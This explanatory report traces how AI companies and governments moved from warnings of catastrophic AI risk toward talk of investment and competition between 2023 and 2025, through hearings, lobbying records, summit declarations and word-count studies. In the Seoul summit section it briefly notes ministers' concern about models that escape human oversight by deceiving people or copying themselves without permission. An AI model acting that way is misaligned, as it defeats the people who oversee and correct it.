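# How AI Firms and Governments Changed What They Said About AI Risk, 2023–2025

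## The actors, the proposed rules and the question of motive

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked US senators for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). When a senator asked him on 8 May 2025 about a European-style government approval process for AI, he said it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Over the same two years, other firms and several governments also went from warning of catastrophe to talking mostly about investment and competition.

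### The firms and the governments

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the best models of the day. A law needs a firmer threshold, such as the one in SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

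The *frontier firms* are the companies that train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, often appears alongside them in Washington and Brussels. These companies have never all held the same position. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed". The following year, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios's *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Because Meta's leaders had not signed the warning, its opposition to the bill is easier to explain than OpenAI's.

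The 2023 warnings concerned *catastrophic risk*, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or loss of human control over AI. Bias, fraud and job loss are also serious harms, but they belong to a different debate. The same document often covers both subjects. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), for example, covers biological and cyber threats as well as discrimination and privacy. Someone who only counted the word "risk" in speeches could therefore miss that a speaker had stopped discussing one subject and continued discussing the other.

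Four governments matter most. In the United States, the president, Congress and the states can all make AI policy, and they often disagree. President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several states have passed their own AI laws, which raises the question of *federal pre-emption*, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative. Under his Labour successor, Keir Starmer, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). France hosted that summit. The European Union wrote the AI Act, the most comprehensive binding law on AI.

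What the US and British governments said about AI risk may have changed only because voters replaced their leaders, without anyone changing their mind. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, held office throughout the period, so they are the closer parallel to a chief executive who changed his message.

### What "regulation" can mean

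In 2023, Altman proposed *licensing*, a legal requirement to hold a revocable government permit to develop or offer certain models. He wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Licensing works roughly as it does for pilots, who qualify once and may then fly until the authority objects. *Pre-approval* requires official permission before each release of a model, much as each new medicine must pass before anyone may sell it.

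The two rules overlap in practice, because an agency that can revoke a firm's licence over an unsafe model has much of the power of an agency that must approve the model first. But they are different rules, and Altman's two famous answers were not about exactly the same one.

Other proposals leave the decision to release with the firm:

- An *audit* sends outsiders to inspect a model or check a firm's compliance. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, describes the agency Altman proposed in 2023 as one that would audit models as well as license them.
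- *Disclosure* obliges a firm to publish something, such as its test results or its safety procedures. SB 1047 would have required companies to test their models and disclose their safety protocols, as ABC News explained in *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.
- *Liability* makes a developer answer in law for harm. The same California bill would have imposed a form of it, as Gluck (2024) wrote in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

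One bill can combine several of these, as SB 1047 did. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that a company "supports regulation" unless they also know which kind, for which models, and with what penalty.

A *binding rule* is a legal duty that the state can punish a firm for breaking, while a *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law enforces, though the content of the two may be nearly identical. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. A little over a year later, three of those four opposed a bill that would have made safety testing compulsory. Government review before release can also be voluntary. Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that Altman confirmed in September 2026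 that the Trump administration had reviewed OpenAI's new Astra model, and stressed that the firm had taken part by choice.

A *safety framework* is a firm's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Firms first wrote these policies voluntarily, but California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, now requires the largest developers to publish them.

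### Belief, statement, demand and lobbying

Discussions of the change between 2023 and 2025 often fail to distinguish four things: how large a speaker thinks the risk is, what the speaker says about it, which rule the speaker asks for in public, and which rule the speaker works for in private. OpenAI's dealings with the EU show why the last should be considered separately. In September 2022 the company sent EU officials a paper arguing against treating its general-purpose systems as "high risk", the label that triggered the AI Act's strictest duties. In the spring of 2023 Altman toured world capitals calling for global regulation. Perrigo (2023) obtained the lobbying records through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The records are good evidence of what the company wanted from that law, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous Altman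 thought AI was.

A hypothetical firm, Alder, illustrates the separation. At the start, its director privately estimates a 5 per cent chance of a mass-casualty AI accident within ten years. She says in speeches that AI could kill a great many people, and she calls for licensing. Her lobbyists ask legislators for a licensing law.

Suppose new test results lower her private estimate to 1 per cent, but she continues the speeches, the demand and the lobbying because a retreat would embarrass the firm. In a second case, the estimate stays at 5 per cent, but she drops the warning from her speeches because audiences have tired of it. Alder still wants licensing, but now argues for it on grounds of national security. In a third, she keeps the estimate and the warning but publicly asks only for disclosure, to calm investors, while her lobbyists quietly press for licensing as before. In a fourth, the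 public statements stay the same, but the lobbyists begin asking for a threshold just high enough to exempt Alder's own models.

An outsider would notice the missing warning and the new public demand within days. The lobbying might become public later if somebody requested the right documents, but the director's estimate might never do so.

In this report, a *changed belief* is a real revision of how likely, how near or how preventable someone thinks the harm is, or of whether they think a rule would help. Someone can therefore sincerely give up on licensing without thinking AI is any safer. Altman offered an explanation of this sort in 2025, when he told senators that some policy was good, but that as he had "learned more about how the world works" he had grown more afraid of rules that went too far.

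The rival account begins with incentives. A speaker's *regulatory stakes* are the likelihood of a binding rule multiplied by what the rule would cost that speaker:

regulatory stakes = probability of the rule × cost to the speaker

Suppose a rule would cost a firm $500 million. If the rule has a 2 per cent chance of passing, its expected cost is $10 million. If the chance rises to 40 per cent, the expected cost is $200 million, and the firm has twenty times as much reason to fight the rule, even though the technology has not changed. An established company may instead gain from a rule, for example if it can easily afford a licence that keeps smaller rivals out. Some critics suspected this kind of motive behind the extinction warning of 2023, so the charge of insincerity can apply to the earlier alarm as well as to the later calm.

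*Strategic repositioning* means changing what one says because the gains from saying it have changed, while one's belief stays the same. It does not require a lie, since a chief executive who still fears a catastrophe can stop mentioning it.

Economists have two terms that help in judging such cases. *Cheap talk* is a statement that someone can make without losing anything or committing to anything. A *costly signal* is an act that requires a sacrifice someone would not make unless they held the belief it expresses. A speech about extinction is usually close to cheap talk. Holding back a profitable model for six months because it failed a safety test is closer to a costly signal, provided the firm had no commercial reason for the delay.

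### Who pays when a speaker misstates its belief

The motives of firms and governments matter because others act on what they say. Legislators depend on the companies for much of what they know about unreleased models. The countries at Bletchley resolved to build a shared understanding of the risks, which is hard to do with partners who are not fully candid about their views.

A small calculation shows how the cost can shift from one firm to another. Two firms face a possible accident that would cost each of them 100. Either can spend 10 on precautions, and each firm's precautions cut the chance of the accident by 8 percentage points. A firm that spends alone pays 10 and saves an expected 8. If both spend, each pays 10 and saves an expected 16. The first firm announces that it takes the danger very seriously and will pay its share. The second believes this and spends its 10, but the first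 privately thinks the danger trivial and spends nothing. The second is now 2 worse off than if neither had acted, and the first, if the danger is real, saves 8 at its competitor's expense.

Understatement can do similar damage. If a government privately expects AI-assisted attacks but plays them down to attract investment, its neighbours go without defences they would otherwise have built. In both cases, the loss falls on those who believed the statement.

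### Timeline, September 2022 to December 2025

Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, the governments met in Seoul, where AI companies signed a commitment on frontier safety, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year pause on state AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The pause was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

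| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI sends EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act, which Perrigo makes public in June 2023 |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman proposes a licensing agency to a US Senate panel, as PBS reports |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven firms |
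| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK government hosts the Bletchley summit; 28 countries and the EU adopt its declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Governments and firms meet at the AI Seoul Summit, by the dates CSIS gives |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, as Brice reports |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the Paris AI Action Summit; Hallam reports that the US and UK decline to sign |
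| 8 May 2025 | Altman rejects prior government approval before a Senate committee, in Lima-Strong's transcript |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 against the pause on state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government reports |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws |

### Three explanations

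Within days of the 2025 hearing, observers were asking what had changed. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. His guess is a version of the first explanation, strategic repositioning. If that explanation is right, public warnings should fade as costly rules come closer, and private lobbying should often contradict public demands.

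The second explanation is that the actors' beliefs changed, which implies that their conduct changed along with their words. A firm that now sees the danger as smaller or more distant can be expected to guard against it less and to express the same view in its internal documents as in its speeches. If the firm has lost faith only in a particular rule, it can be expected to guard against the danger as before.

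The third explanation is that the setting changed more than the speakers did, so the same person asked the same question at both dates would have answered in much the same way. The 2023 hearing was about safety, while the 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". By then a different party held power, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, free model in January 2025. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* linked the new tone across industry and government to both developments.

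The third explanation, a change in setting, is the hardest to isolate because a new setting can also change a speaker's beliefs or incentives. A change of government alters the odds that a rule will pass, which changes the regulatory stakes. A rival's unexpected success can lead an honest person to revise a forecast. The setting is a separate explanation only where a speaker's beliefs and incentives stayed the same and the words still changed.

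## What frontier firms said in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI changed its position more than any other leading firm. In May 2023 it asked governments to license powerful AI and wrote of existential risk. Two years later it wanted its cooperation with the US government to be voluntary, and Altman's written testimony to the Senate did not mention extinction. Google changed its tone in the same direction, although it had never wanted a licensing agency. Anthropic still asked for compulsory tests in 2025, and Meta's leaders had never endorsed the 2023 warning.

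### OpenAI's requests in May 2023

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), written for the hearing of 16 May, called the regulation of AI "essential" and sketched how it might work. Companies would test their most powerful models before release, partly with outside testers, and publish the results. To enforce this, Altman said, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing any model above a capability threshold. A broad range of experts would keep the safety standards up to date, and governments would study how to apply licensing worldwide.

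His written request was softer than the licensing agency he described aloud, because a duty to register may mean only that a firm tells the government a model exists. But he proposed licences for releasing models as well as for developing them. A licence that a firm needs before it can release a model is close to pre-approval, so this request conflicts with his 2025 answer more than the formal difference between the two rules suggests.

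According to The Washington Times (2023), Altman told senators that they could regulate systems by the amount of computing power involved, but that he preferred a threshold based on capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him, he was reluctant to say which capabilities worried him. Regulators can measure computing power fairly easily, but they can apply a capability threshold only after someone has decided which capabilities count and how to test for them.

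Most of Altman's written testimony covered everyday harms, with sections on privacy, children, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. He came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he described tests for abilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security", and an outside group's test of whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could act autonomously. He also wrote that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks" and that the United States should stay in the lead. He was blunter in person, telling the senators, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," as quoted by thezvi.

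Even then, the industry did not agree on licensing. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules of either kind.

Six days later Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote directly about catastrophe in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They discussed systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They thought AI could conceivably outperform experts in most fields within ten years. Given "the possibility of existential risk", they wrote, it was not enough to react to problems as they arose.

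They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a set level of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely systems were deployed. It could find these projects partly by tracking computing power and electricity use. Firms might begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could then implement it. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. Less capable models would be exempt from these controls. They opposed stopping development altogether because they thought a ban would need something like worldwide surveillance and might fail even then.

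### Who signed the extinction statement

The statement of 30 May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but it proposed no rules. Signatories who later opposed a particular law were therefore not breaking a promise, though having signed makes any later silence about the danger itself harder to explain.

Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the warning. Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, the chief executives of Google and Microsoft, did not. Google's statements from 2023 and 2025 are harder to compare than OpenAI's, because Hassabis, who ran its AI laboratory, signed the warning, while other people wrote the 2025 policy statements.

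Meta's absence from the list was consistent with the public position of Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, who argued in 2023 that fears of AI wiping out humanity were misplaced.

### OpenAI's position in 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a national strategy. The wording of the request favoured answers that fit the plan's stated goals. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official archive of the replies, the plan would help to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and avoid unnecessary burdens.

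In its reply of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) proposed that AI companies keep the federal government informed about risks and capabilities "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, the government would protect participating firms from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047. OpenAI cited a count of 781 state AI bills so far that year and warned that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation.

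OpenAI still expressed some concern about dangerous capabilities in the document. It suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, as a single point of contact for the industry. It wanted federal standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them against national security risks, and it wanted the government to share classified intelligence that would help firms deal with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI still wanted government testing, but it now proposed that testing be voluntary, whereas in 2023 it had proposed mandatory tests.

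The main reason OpenAI gave was China. It wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that DeepSeek's new model showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It argued that state laws would make matters worse because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. The performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for a lead that disappears so quickly. Which of them is right depends largely on how much a given rule would slow American firms, which can't be determined from the number of bills.

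Altman was even more optimistic in May. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that the good from AGI would "outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude". He had made a similar claim in 2023, but only about the tools OpenAI had already released. He acknowledged that AGI would create "new risk areas" and had to be safe, and he pointed to OpenAI's own testing. He asked for infrastructure, meaning chips, data, energy and supercomputers, but not for any safety rules.

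He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, so in less than four years. That forecast is evidence against the idea that OpenAI calmed down because powerful AI seemed further away. If the firm's estimate of the danger did fall, the cause was more likely greater confidence in its safety methods or in society's ability to cope.

At the hearing, Altman supported some regulation. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said that "there need to be some guardrails" and agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. He also accepted that children needed much more protection than adults. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to set AI standards, he replied,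 "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered yes. Goldman noted that Altman said little about AI safety, a subject he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

He still preferred voluntary arrangements in September 2026. Discussing the voluntary review of Astra, he told Axios that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable.

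### Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

The other firms also answered the White House in March 2025, and *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes their submissions at length. Google asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws that affected frontier models. It supported technical reports on models as long as firms did not have to reveal trade secrets, and it wanted rules to distinguish between autocorrect and AI in an emergency room. Abiri quotes Google's warning that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

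Google's opposition to new regulators dates from at least June 2023, when it told the US Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, guided by NIST, to a new department for AI. But its emphasis did change. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) cites two articles by Pichai that show this. In "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI" (2020), he wrote that good frameworks would "consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In February 2025 he wrote that successful policy addresses risks "without stymying innovation".

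Anthropic kept its central demand. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that he recommended testing and auditing powerful new models. In 2025 the company wrote that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical national security risks, a condition that makes this weaker than an unconditional demand for testing. It also asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, develop its own ability to evaluate models, and strengthen export controls on computing hardware and on certain model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. Anthropic based its case largely on national security, so its language suited the new administration even where its request had changed little.

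Meta called open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, the foundation of American leadership. It warned that differing state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment" and opposed export controls on open models.

Microsoft did change what it said. Its May 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* supported licences for the most capable models. In 2025, Microsoft said that wide adoption of AI depended on public trust and called proper funding for NIST vital. The written evidence that Brad Smith, its president, gave the Senate in May 2025 was mostly about electricity, training and exports. Smith began with "More electricians" when a senator asked each witness for the five words they most needed to hear from government.

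| Firm | Size of risk claimed | Rule asked for in 2023 | Rule asked for in 2025 | Reason given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: possible extinction. 2025: "new risk areas", with far larger benefits | Licences and an international inspectorate | Voluntary testing; pre-emption of state laws | Competition with China |
| Google | 2023: possible extinction (Hassabis). 2025: risks that vary with the use | Existing regulators, guided by NIST | Pre-emption of state laws on frontier models | Global competition |
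| Anthropic | 2023: possible extinction. 2025: possible critical risks to national security | Testing and auditing of powerful models | Compulsory tests where evidence shows a risk; stronger export controls | National security |
| Meta | 2023: fears of extinction misplaced (LeCun). 2025: more about the burden of rules than about risk | None beyond the White House's voluntary commitments | Pre-emption of state laws; no export controls on open models | American leadership through open models |
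| Microsoft | 2023: possible extinction (Scott). 2025: more about public trust than about catastrophe | Licences for the most capable models | A well-funded NIST and common standards | Trust and wide adoption |

### Studies of the change in language

Quotations from a few hearings and filings can mislead, so several researchers have tried to measure the change. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 executives and investors who have great power over AI's funding and development. He gathered their articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words, and kept two texts each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. He then coded the 14 texts, sentence by sentence, for what he calls techno-supremacy, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Each text received a score:

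adherence = points for techno-supremacy − points against it

Pérez-Urbina gives each coded sentence one or two points, then divides the sum by the text's length so that long texts do not score higher just for being long. In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, at two points each, and four that put efficiency first, at one point each. That makes 16 points, or 8 per 1,000 words, and two more points for how the text answers concerns about AI bring the total to 10. If the text also gets 5 points for contradicting these ideas, admitting risks or proposing remedies other than technology, its adherence is 10 − 5 = 5.

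Five of the seven people scored higher in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai went from slightly sceptical in 2020 to strongly enthusiastic in 2025. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may come from a text's purpose and audience rather than a change of conviction. For example, Amodei's 2023 text was a speech about Anthropic's safety framework at the British summit, while his 2024 text was an essay about the good that AI could do, where almost anyone would sound more hopeful.

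The dates are a bigger problem for comparing 2023 with 2025. Both of Altman's texts are from 2024, and Pichai's article is the only text from 2025. No one in the set has texts from both 2023 and 2025, and three of the seven people are investors rather than heads of AI firms. The study is fair evidence that enthusiasm rose among powerful people in AI, but it does not measure OpenAI's reversal. The score also measures trust in technology rather than fear of it, and a person can have a lot of both.

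Pérez-Urbina reads too much into the fact that 18 of his 19 executives and investors did not sign a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. He takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety debate of the time, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among the 18, and all three signed the extinction statement two months later.

Carvão and colleagues drew on far more text, all of it from early 2025, when the White House received 10,068 comments on the Action Plan. They read 45 of these closely, including 16 from large technology companies, and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the whole set by type of author and by outlook. They discarded 485 comments as off-topic, unserious or too vague. All but 265 of the remaining 9,583 came from what they call civil society, which includes private individuals. In a trial, Gemini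 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99 per cent of author types and about 85 per cent of outlooks, though these figures do not measure accuracy, since both models could be wrong.

The researchers classed OpenAI and Meta as "accelerationists", who want speed and few rules, and Microsoft as a "responsible AI advocate", which favours voluntary standards and transparency. They placed Google partly in each group. They found little advocacy for safety in the industry, with Anthropic as the notable exception, although they grouped the chipmaker Intel with Anthropic for its proposals on secure hardware.

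For the frontier firms, the close reading is more reliable than the automatic labels. The researchers instructed Gemini to label comments about a global AI race or export controls as national security, and not as "responsible AI", even if they mentioned risk governance, unless they focused clearly on fairness or ethics. A firm that defended oversight in the language the administration had invited could therefore end up grouped with the national security hawks. The study also has no counterpart from 2023, so it can show the firms' positions in March 2025 but not how much they had changed.

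One result seems to point the other way. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts key terms in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Words such as "safe" and "safety" became much more common in the years when the firm was moving away from licensing. The last column below shows the count for "governance" divided by the count for "safety".

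| Year | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Governance" | "Governance" per 100 uses of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 33 | 8.6 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 5 | 1.6 |

These are raw counts, which rise whenever a company publishes more, and a firm that releases more products also writes more safety documentation. Wilfley and colleagues found that the typical phrases changed as well. By mid-2025 "safety" often appeared in terms such as "safety testing" and "safety check", which they interpret as the language of compliance and evaluation. The growth in "safety" is therefore compatible with what Altman told the Senate, because OpenAI could write more about its own tests while asking for fewer laws. The decline of "governance" relative to "safety" fits this reading, but the numbers are small, and some uses of "governance" in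 2023 may refer to OpenAI's own board, which dismissed Altman that November and soon had to reinstate him.

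## What governments said from Bletchley to Paris

Governments also went from warning of catastrophe to promoting investment, but at different times and for different stated reasons. The United States changed its position abruptly when a new president took office. France turned against binding rules for general-purpose AI in the same month that it signed the Bletchley warning, a year before that president was elected. Britain continued much of its safety work under a new name but did not produce the law it had promised.

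### Four summits

Britain convened the Bletchley summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In their declaration, the governments wrote that deliberate misuse or a failure to control a system might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

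The governments at Bletchley promised much less than the warning might suggest. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies that could differ from country to country, and meet again in 2024. In the text the UK government published, they also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a theme that later dominated in Paris.

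All 28 countries at the Bletchley summit adopted its declaration, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. On the second day, a smaller group backed a statement on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI firms as backers, but not China.

The same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the summit and set safety, innovation and inclusivity as its goals, which the leaders called "interrelated". The declaration no longer used the word "catastrophic", but the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the dangers in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. Their statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*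 (2024), covers models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

The ministers also promised to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks became severe, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China took part in the talks in person but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had adopted the Bletchley text, are also missing from the signatory list in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

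In Seoul, the firms went further than the governments. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme case, a firm would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

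Keeping that promise would be a costly signal. But each firm chose its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and no law enforced them. The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also let firms change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

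France had different aims for its summit in February 2025. The organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI sector and make the region a credible competitor to the United States and China, according to the Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). An Élysée briefing (reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2025) described a coalition of European companies that would prepare the ground for "tomorrow's international artificial intelligence champions". The summit closed with twelve-figure investments, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025).

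The Paris statement was mostly about subjects other than catastrophe. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the participants said they had launched actions to "advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides". They commended the two earlier summits for their work on AI safety, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Their absence is stronger evidence of a change than the friendlier tone, because the governments had set themselves a task and a deadline.

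When the statement came out, China and 57 other countries had signed it, along with the EU and the African Union, according to Business Standard (2025). The United States and Britain refused, but their stated concerns differed. The US vice president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to attack excessive regulation. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

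India, which hosted the summit in February 2026, wanted to spread the benefits of AI more widely and to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in most sections the governments only "take note of" a new platform or set of principles. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

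The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed this text. The ministry lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The US was therefore willing to sign some summit declarations, even though it had refused to sign the one in Paris. A text that commits governments to almost nothing is also much easier to sign, so the longer list is poor evidence that governments agreed more in 2026 than in 2023.

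### Word counts

The table below shows how often five words appear in three summit declarations and in a June 2025 statement by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The counts include section headings, plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not titles or lists of signatories. The Seoul row covers only the leaders' declaration, and the G7 row includes the annex.

| Text | "Safety" | "Catastrophic" | "Risk" | "Opportunity" | "Innovation" |
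|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 12 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| G7, June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Over successive summits, governments dropped words about danger from their texts but did not replace them with words about opportunity. They had already opened the Bletchley text with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and the New Delhi text uses "opportunities" only once. In its language about danger, the Paris statement falls between the Seoul and New Delhi texts, since it still mentions AI safety but not catastrophe.

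These counts have limits. "Catastrophic" appears only once in the Bletchley Declaration, so its disappearance is a change of one word. The leaders' Seoul Declaration is much shorter than Bletchley's but uses "safety" at about the same rate. The ministers who met the next day never wrote "catastrophic" either, but they used "severe" eight times, mostly about weapons and loss of control. Governments defined the subject more precisely in Seoul, though someone who searched only for "catastrophic" would conclude that they had dropped it.

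Two similar sentences show the change better than the totals do. At Bletchley, the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The later sentence refers to "aspects" instead of "risks" and no longer calls the work urgent.

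### The United States

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Biden's officials had also promoted safety abroad. Kraus recounts that Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said the G7's code of conduct for AI developers was "built heavily upon" the voluntary commitments that firms had made to the White House. The administration also introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI and reached an understanding with China about limiting AI in decisions on nuclear weapons.

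Vance presented the new policy in Paris on 11 February 2025, in a speech of about fifteen minutes. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, after telling the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, described the speech as a vision of innovation above regulation and international accords. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities:

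- keeping American AI the world's standard
- avoiding excessive regulation
- removing ideological bias from AI
- making AI's growth good for workers

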